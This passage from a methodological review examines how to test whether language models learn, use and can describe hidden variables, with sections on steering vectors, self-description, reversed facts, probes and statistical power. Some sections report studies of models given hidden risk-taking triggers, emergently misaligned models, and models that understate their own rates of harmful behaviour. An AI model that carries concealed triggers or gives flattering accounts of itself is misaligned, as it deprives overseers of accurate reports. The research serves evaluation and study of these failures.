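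The one-layer training had mostly taught the model to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the layer's output. Training such a vector directly, without LoRA, worked as well or better. In the Locations task, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the city's code name, so it must have made the model treat the code somewhat like the real city. Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that the model already has an internal representation of the concept, which many of its abilities use, and that training activates it.

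The vocabulary tokens that best matched the Tokyo vector were fragments such as "teger" and "URI", which have no link to Tokyo, so the vector cannot be read as a label. The researchers also computed the difference between the model's activations for a real name, such as London, and for its code. Adding this difference worked well in the early layers too, but it had little in common with the trained vectors. Vectors from different training runs on the same function also differed considerably. The same hidden variable can therefore take several internal forms, which makes it hard to find by looking for a form chosen in advance.

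### Describing a trained behaviour

A model's own behaviour can be a hidden variable. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to always choose the riskier of two options, without labelling which one was risky. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. A model uses the variable when it makes a risky choice and states it when it describes itself this way.

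Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to make risky choices, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get a person to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the replies that correctly described the trained behaviour.

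| Trained behaviour | Model | Correct self-descriptions, one layer trained | Correct self-descriptions, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 85% | 82% |
| Target word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 72% |
| Target word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 68% |

The paper gives no scores for untrained models on these questions. The nearest thing to a baseline is a test in which the researchers added the steering vector for one behaviour and asked about the other. The model gave the target description 18% to 22% of the time for insecure code and 10% to 11% for risky choices. The researchers conclude that a model learns each self-description separately and doesn't gain a general ability to describe itself.

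These statements might not be reports about the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to make safe choices and found that the tokens closest to the resulting vector included "cautious" and "lowering". If training makes the whole idea of caution more prominent, that change could produce both the safe choices and the answer "safety" to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", without the model drawing on anything about its own choices.

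An experiment with a conditional behaviour supports this suspicion. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could then report that they had such a trigger, although training had never asked them to. When Wang, Engels and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3, the model acted correctly on almost all new examples, but it scored lower on questions about the trigger than it had before training. A general idea of risk is not enough to answer those questions, because the model must also describe the condition.

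*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether such statements change when behaviour changes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, and then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than both the original and the repaired models did. This shows that the self-ratings changed with training, but a general shift towards harmful language could produce the same ratings.

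A tester can check for this by also asking the model about others. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 model versions behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked the models to predict their own rates in each situation and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relation. They also asked the models about "capable AI agents in general".

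| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
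| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The controls make the 0.24 result look more like general knowledge of how AI models behave than the modest self-knowledge it would otherwise suggest. When a high rate would be harmful, the models also gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The two kinds of experiment are compatible, because Betley and colleagues trained one strong behaviour into a model and asked about it, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about many behaviours that no one had trained for this purpose. But Blandfort and Pawar's results show why a tester needs a control before treating a correct self-description as a statement of the model's own hidden variable.

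Earlier evidence had pointed the other way. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. Blandfort and Pawar also found that such training can help models predict the behaviour it covers, but the gains did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the model partly described how it had behaved before training.

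A model can also act on a fact that its training data only states. *Taken out of context* (2023), an earlier paper by Berglund and colleagues, trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German. When a prompt cast the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, though the training text had only described this behaviour.

### The bridge entity as a hidden variable

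The bridge entity in a composed question, such as Hay in the question about Russ's spouse, resembles a hidden variable. Unlike the identity of City 50337, Hay appears in the training data, so a tester can easily ask the model who Russ's spouse is and see whether it can state the answer.

The models of Balesni and colleagues passed that check, so they could state the variable, but they could not use it without writing it out. They could find the city if they wrote the spouse's name first, and otherwise did no better than chance. The food questions in the Locations task show the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 gave the right dish a probability well above chance, which Treutlein and colleagues describe as two-step reasoning, since the model has to work out the country before it can choose the food.

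Naming the right dish doesn't prove that the model took two steps. Training may have made the code act like the city inside the network, as with John Doe and Tokyo in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The steering vectors found in Gemma 3 make this a realistic possibility.

A tester therefore needs to look inside the model. Treutlein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues that found evidence in models' hidden representations that they carry out such steps without a chain of thought. But finding Hay in a hidden state, for example with a probe, doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

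To test dependence, the tester has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the model answers "Showing" for Russ. The tester replaces the part of the hidden state that represents Hay with the part that represents someone born in another city, and leaves the question unchanged. If the answer changes to that other city, the model was using the bridge entity. If it doesn't change, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the tester may have replaced the wrong part.

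Wang, Engels and colleagues ran a test of this general kind in their trigger experiment. They took the signals that the last token uses to select information from earlier tokens, and replaced them with those of the untrained model. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. The risky behaviour therefore depended on the model selecting information from the trigger, although it couldn't report having one. They call this evidence preliminary.

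### Facts a model can recall but not build on

A model may also know the bridge entity well but fail to learn anything new that depends on it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls a fact active if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall. A fact is inert in a given task if the model can recall it but can't generalise from it.

The experiment starts with a relation the model already knows, such as the continent of each place, and gives each answer an arbitrary label. For example, Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra". The model is then fine-tuned on sentences from an imaginary novel in which, for example, the emblem of Italy is a crab. The sentences don't mention continents or the labelling rule. The test is whether the model gives the right emblem for places left out of training, such as Munich. The continent is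 the hidden variable, and the model can succeed only if it groups places the way the continents do.

The experiment used 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model saw each training example 80 times and learned them all perfectly. How well the models handled new places varied widely from relation to relation.

To explain the differences, Mehri and Schütze took two measurements before fine-tuning. Recall is how often the model ranks the right answer first among the relation's possible answers, for instance by putting Europe above the other continents after "Paris is located in". Linear readability is how well a linear probe predicts the same answer from the model's hidden state for the word "Paris". They then calculated how strongly each measurement correlated, across the 70 relations, with accuracy on new places.

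| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy on new places | Same, after controlling for the other measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Across the 11 models, linear readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the places or people appeared in pretraining text. In a test on the smallest model, replacing the animals with 13 other kinds of label hardly changed the result.

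The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. If a model gave Munich the emblem "zebra", the researchers translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether the probe or the original model had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of the 37,571 mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the questions. It was among the top three by recall for 11.5% of mistakes, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

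Part of this correlation is unsurprising. The probe learns from examples to sort places into continents, and fine-tuning teaches the model to sort the same places into the same groups under other names, so a relation that is easy for one should be easy for the other. The much weaker correlation with recall is more informative. The evidence is also correlational, since Mehri and Schütze compared relations that already differed and did not make any relation more readable to see whether learning improved.

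Their measure of recall is also lenient, because it ranks only the relation's possible answers, by their first tokens. An inert fact here is one whose answer the model can pick from a list, which is a weaker ability than stating it unaided.

### What a failure to state the variable shows

When a model uses a hidden variable but can't state it, the tester may have asked badly. In the Functions task, some of the random function names began with "py", and the model sometimes answered with a line that looked like Python's description of a function in memory. In the Parity task, fine-tuning only on zeros and ones left the models poor at giving any other kind of answer. The researchers fixed this for several of the tests of whether a model could use the variable by adding a few worked examples with other variables, which showed the form of the answer without revealing any hidden value.

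The form of a question can matter as much as its wording. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly for a rate, they found a correlation of only 0.04, partly because the models gave near-zero rates for bad behaviour. When they asked which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22.

A bad question can't explain every failure. After the same training, GPT-3.5 defined the function x − 1 but not x + 5 when asked the same question about each. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned that x + 5 adds a small number but have trouble stating exactly which one. They also list random variation between training runs as a possible cause.

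Alternatively, the model may never have learned the rule. The inputs ranged from −99 to 98, and the training data showed each input for each function about 13 times on average. A model could memorise the 198 outputs for each function and answer new prompts correctly without having a rule to state. Correct answers inside that range are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the hidden variable. Inputs outside the range, such as 150, are a better test because a memorised table would not contain them.

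The model may also hold the variable in a form that isn't tied to words. Gemma 3's risky behaviour changed with the trigger on nearly every new example, so the model must have represented the trigger in some way, but its answers to direct questions didn't reveal it. Training had linked the trigger only to a choice between two options, not to a description. The Tokyo vector is a less extreme case, because the model could answer some questions about the city even though the vector matched no word for it.

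## Testing against chance and reading conflicting results

A model that never learned a fact and a model that learned it weakly can get the same score, especially when the test has few questions. A tester who finds no sign that a model learned a fact should therefore check whether the test could have detected weak learning.

### How much a small test can rule out

Suppose a model answers none of 30 reversed questions correctly. If its true accuracy on facts of this kind is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

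p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a model gets 0 out of 30 questions right, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its true accuracy is below about 9.5% (a one-sided bound). This doesn't rule out guessing among the 30 trained names, since a model that guessed would get every question wrong 36% of the time. The tester would need a score of zero on at least 89 facts to bring the bound below the guessing rate of 3.3%. One of the reversal tests of Coda-Forno and colleagues held out 200 facts, so a score of 0% there limits the true accuracy to about 1.5%.

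With 30 four-option questions, guessing gives 7.5 right answers on average. A guesser gets 12 or more right 5.1% of the time and 13 or more 2.2% of the time, so a tester who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm needs 13 right answers, or 43%. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would reach 13 less than half the time.

Small tests also exaggerate the effects they do find. If the true accuracy is 30%, the model gets at least 13 answers right about 8% of the time. When it does, its measured advantage over chance is at least 18 points, while its true advantage is five. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that experiments too small for their purpose were common in language research, and listed exaggerated findings among the consequences.

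The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for comparing right and wrong names. Let s be the standard deviation of the log-probability difference across n facts. With the usual 5% threshold (two-sided) and 80% power, the smallest average difference that the test can reliably detect is

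δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s / √n

| Facts | Highest true accuracy consistent with zero right | Right answers needed with four options | Smallest detectable log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 13 (43.3%) | 0.51 s |
| 200 | 1.5% | 61 (30.5%) | 0.20 s |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 274 (27.4%) | 0.09 s |

The differences and p-values that Berglund and colleagues published for their 30 pairs imply that s was about 3 in most runs. Their test could therefore reliably detect only an average difference of about 1.5 or more, and a difference of 1.5 makes the right name four or five times as probable as the wrong one. Once the data are in, a confidence interval is more useful than the power. The right names scored higher in only one run, by 0.28, and the interval for that run goes from about −0.9 to +1.4, which is consistent with anything from a clear disadvantage to a fourfold advantage.

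Scoring answers by probability instead of as right or wrong gives a more precise estimate from the same questions. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scoring each question by that probability gives a variance of 1/12, while scoring the greedy answer as right or wrong gives 1/4. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore needs three times as many questions for the same precision.

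### Permutation tests

A permutation test shows what average scores to expect if the pairing of questions and answers means nothing. The tester scores every question with every answer and averages the scores of the correct pairs, then repeatedly reassigns the answers to the questions at random and recalculates the average. Every arrangement uses each answer once, so a popular answer can't give the correct pairing an advantage.

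In the earlier example with Daphne, Uriah and Mary, the log-probabilities of the three right pairs add up to −19. There are six ways to assign three names to three questions, and each of the other five adds up to −21 or −22. The right pairing has the highest total, but a pairing picked at random would have it one time in six, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Three facts can never give a lower p-value, however strong the link.

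With 30 facts there are far too many arrangements to try, so the tester draws a random sample. If m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as high as the real pairing, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, explain that the more obvious b/m is wrong because the real pairing is itself one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be zero. In their genetics example, a researcher runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect. With b/m, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no later correction for multiple testing could remove them. With 9,999 shuffles, the correct formula never gives less than 0.0001.

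*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) avoids this floor in a test for whether a model has trained on a benchmark. It divides the benchmark into parts, compares the log-probability of each part in its original order with the average over shuffled orders, and runs a t-test on the differences. The t-test can give much smaller p-values, but it assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed.

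As with any random-answer baseline, the tester should shuffle only answers of the same kind, such as directors among directors.

### Facts, wordings and training runs

Asking about 30 facts in ten wordings gives 300 scores, but these are not 300 independent pieces of evidence. A model that has learned a fact tends to do better on all ten wordings. If each fact has k wordings and the correlation between two scores for the same fact is r, then n facts are worth

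n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent scores. For 30 facts, ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 55. If the wordings always succeed or fail together, it is 30. A tester who counted zero out of 300 as independent results would report an upper bound of 1.0% on accuracy instead of 9.5%.

The simplest remedy is to average the scores across wordings of each fact and treat the average as one observation, as Berglund and colleagues did. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, similarly writes six paraphrases of each question but counts the question as the independent unit. The alternative is to keep all the scores and calculate a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between scores in the same group.

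Clustered standard errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On a set of mathematics questions that repeats each question in several languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

Results also vary with the training seed, and testing more facts can't replace training with more seeds. The spread across facts shows how much a result would change with other facts, but estimating how much it would change if researchers trained the model again requires the spread across seeds. Three runs on the same 200 facts also can't be counted as a test of 600 facts. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a self-improvement method based on majority voting that changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs. A researcher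 who had stopped after the first run would have reported an improvement. Because it has only three seeds, the paper reports the spread instead of a combined p-value.

When a language model grades the replies, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found in two applications that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the same grader scores them all.

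Running many tests also produces false alarms. Fifteen independent tests at the 5% level, such as five measurements on three seeds, will produce at least one false alarm about 54% of the time when no effect exists. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* (2026) includes in a software library for comparing models, corrects for this. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/15, the second with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

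### Chance-corrected accuracy

To compare tests with different numbers of options, a tester can use the correction that Izawa and colleagues applied, (accuracy − q) / (1 − q), where q is the accuracy expected from guessing. Three different raw scores can then mean the same thing. The last column gives the standard error for a test of 200 questions:

| Options | Raw accuracy | Chance | Corrected accuracy | Standard error of corrected accuracy |
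|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 28% | 10% | 20% | 3.5 points |

Correcting for guessing makes the average scores comparable, but not equally precise. The two-option test has twice the standard error of the ten-option test, because guessing adds more noise when it succeeds more often.

If the number of options varies within a test, the tester can correct each question's score for guessing separately, as in *MuseBench* (2026). With K options, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1/(K − 1), so a wrong answer to a four-option question loses a third of a point. *STEER-ME* (2025) uses the same rule, which also appears in exams that penalise guessing.

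*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets q to the accuracy of the best constant answer, which can be higher than one divided by the number of options. Suppose that A is right on 40% of questions and B, C and D on 20% each. A model that always answers A scores 40% without knowing anything. A model that guesses A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 34%, which is still above the 25% it would get by guessing uniformly. Because letter preferences can change the chance score in this way, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) estimates each model's preferences before simulating its guesses.

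### A worked study of 200 reversed facts

The following study and its results are invented. A language model makes up 200 film directors and a film for each. The tester fine-tunes a second model on 30 wordings of each fact, always with the director's name first. All the directors' names have the same number of tokens.

The tester takes every measurement before and after training, so the untrained model serves as a control. The tester averages the log-probabilities over ten new wordings of each question before doing any statistics. The other tests use one wording chosen in advance.

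| Measurement | Chance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward question, right film produced | about 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Reversed question, right name produced | 0.5% if guessing among the names | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed question, log-probability advantage of the right name | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Reversed question, average rank among the 200 names | 100.5 | 92 | 80 |
| Reversed question, right name chosen from four | 25% | 28.5% | 71% |
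| Probe prefers the right name to a wrong one | 50% | 55% | 75% |

The forward question tests whether the training worked. If the model had produced only 20% of the films, the zero on reversed questions would not be very informative, because most of the facts would be missing in both directions. The model produced 92%, so the tester can say that it learned the facts and that its true accuracy on reversed questions is at most about 1.5%.

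The log-probability advantage compares each name's log-probability after its own film with its log-probability after the other 199 films. The ranks use scores with each name's average subtracted, so neither measurement is biased toward popular names.

The untrained model has an advantage of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.09. It has not seen the facts, but the language model that invented them may have paired French-sounding film titles with French-sounding directors' names. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, found a similar advantage in a real experiment. They replaced the place names in a set of geographical facts with codes and tested a model that had not trained on them. It gave the exact answer only 2.4% of the time but preferred the right answer to a wrong one in 58.5% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. They attribute this to weak biases in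 the structure of the data and the types of answer.

The gain from training is 0.35, but a tester who measured only the trained model would credit training with the whole 0.55. The gain's standard deviation across facts is 1.6, so its standard error is 1.6/√200, or 0.11, and the 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.57. On average, training made the right name about 1.4 times as probable relative to the baseline. The advantage grew for 118 of the 200 facts, so the gain isn't explained by a few exceptional facts. Two more training runs give gains of 0.22 and 0.41. With 30 facts, the same study would have detected a true gain of 0.35 only about one time in five.

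The gain still might not mean that the model has learned a link from film to name. Training may have made it better at using the clue it already had, for example by making French-sounding names more likely after French-sounding titles. To check this, the tester can train a second copy of the model on the same names and films, paired at random, and measure the advantage of the original pairs. If the original pairs also gain about 0.35 in this copy, the apparent reversed knowledge comes from the clue. Pairing the names and films at random from the start is better because it avoids the problem.

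On multiple choice, the untrained model chooses 57 of 200 names correctly, fewer than the 61 needed to beat chance. The trained model chooses 142 correctly, which is 61% after correction for chance. The model can work forward from the printed names, so this large effect is not evidence of a strong reversed link.

The probe has the same weakness. It reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate name, so the model could again have recalled the film from the name. The tester trains it on 160 facts and tests it on the other 40, in rotation, using each name once as the right candidate and once as a wrong one. A second probe trained on random labels scores 50.5%, which is reassuring about the procedure. To look for a reversed link, the tester would have to read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any name appears. If the 200 directors shared ten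 surnames, for example, the tester could train a probe to predict the surname and test it on films left out of training, with a chance level of 10%.

The study therefore supports the conclusion that the model has learned the facts and can use them to recognise a director among several. The model may also have learned to slightly favour the right director when given only the film, but a comparison with the randomly paired copy must first rule out the clue.

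### Five patterns of results

The table assumes that the model passes the forward check and that the untrained model scores at chance.

| Result on the reversed or composed question | Conclusion it permits | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All measures at chance | Any link is smaller than the tests could detect | Calculate that size, then add facts and try other cues |
| Accuracy zero, likelihood above baseline | Training has made the right answer more likely, but not likely enough to come first | Compare with a randomly paired copy; check how many facts improved |
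| Likelihood at baseline, multiple choice high | The model can use the fact when the answer is in view | Train other facts in the opposite order and repeat both tests |
| Free answers right, multiple choice at chance | The model can state the fact but fails to select it from a list | Read the written replies, then score each option without printing the list |
| Output measures at chance, probe positive | The hidden states contain information that a classifier can use | Probe the untrained model; change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes |

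When every measure is at chance, more attempts may not help. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* reports that fine-tuned models failed the reversal test of Berglund and colleagues even with many tries. Training a model to generate names and check each one against the facts it has learned can help only if it has some chance of generating the right name. A tester can read the candidates to distinguish a model that generates the right name and rejects it from one that never generates it.

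In the second pattern, composed questions also need to be tested with the two facts in separate training documents, to rule out the direct association that Balesni and colleagues suspected.

Lin and colleagues found that the same models failed some free-answer tests and some multiple-choice tests, so neither kind of test is always more sensitive. A tester who has time for only two measurements on reversed facts should use multiple choice and compare the likelihood of the correct name with that of other names from the same set. Together, these measurements distinguish between a link from the question to the answer and recall that starts with the answer.

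The fifth pattern needs the most care, and the form of the probe's control matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for the random-label tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) is one that only memorises. When the test uses facts that the probe never saw, memorising can't help, so a control probe should score near 50%, and that score mainly shows that no test labels leaked into training.

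A useful control removes the information of interest but keeps everything else the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states along a chain of thought would lead to a right answer. States at some positions lead to right answers more often than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and probes trained on the real labels still did better than these controls. For trained facts, the equivalent is to shuffle labels within each type of question.

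Gekhman and colleagues showed that a probe can beat every output score they tried, but the fifth pattern sometimes appears because the tester measured the output under the wrong conditions. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. Its hidden states shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but its answers stayed like those of a model trained on good advice until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily too. The experiment concerned behaviour rather than facts and used only one reasoning model, but it is still a reason to repeat the output tests with reasoning both on and off before concluding that a model holds something it can't express.
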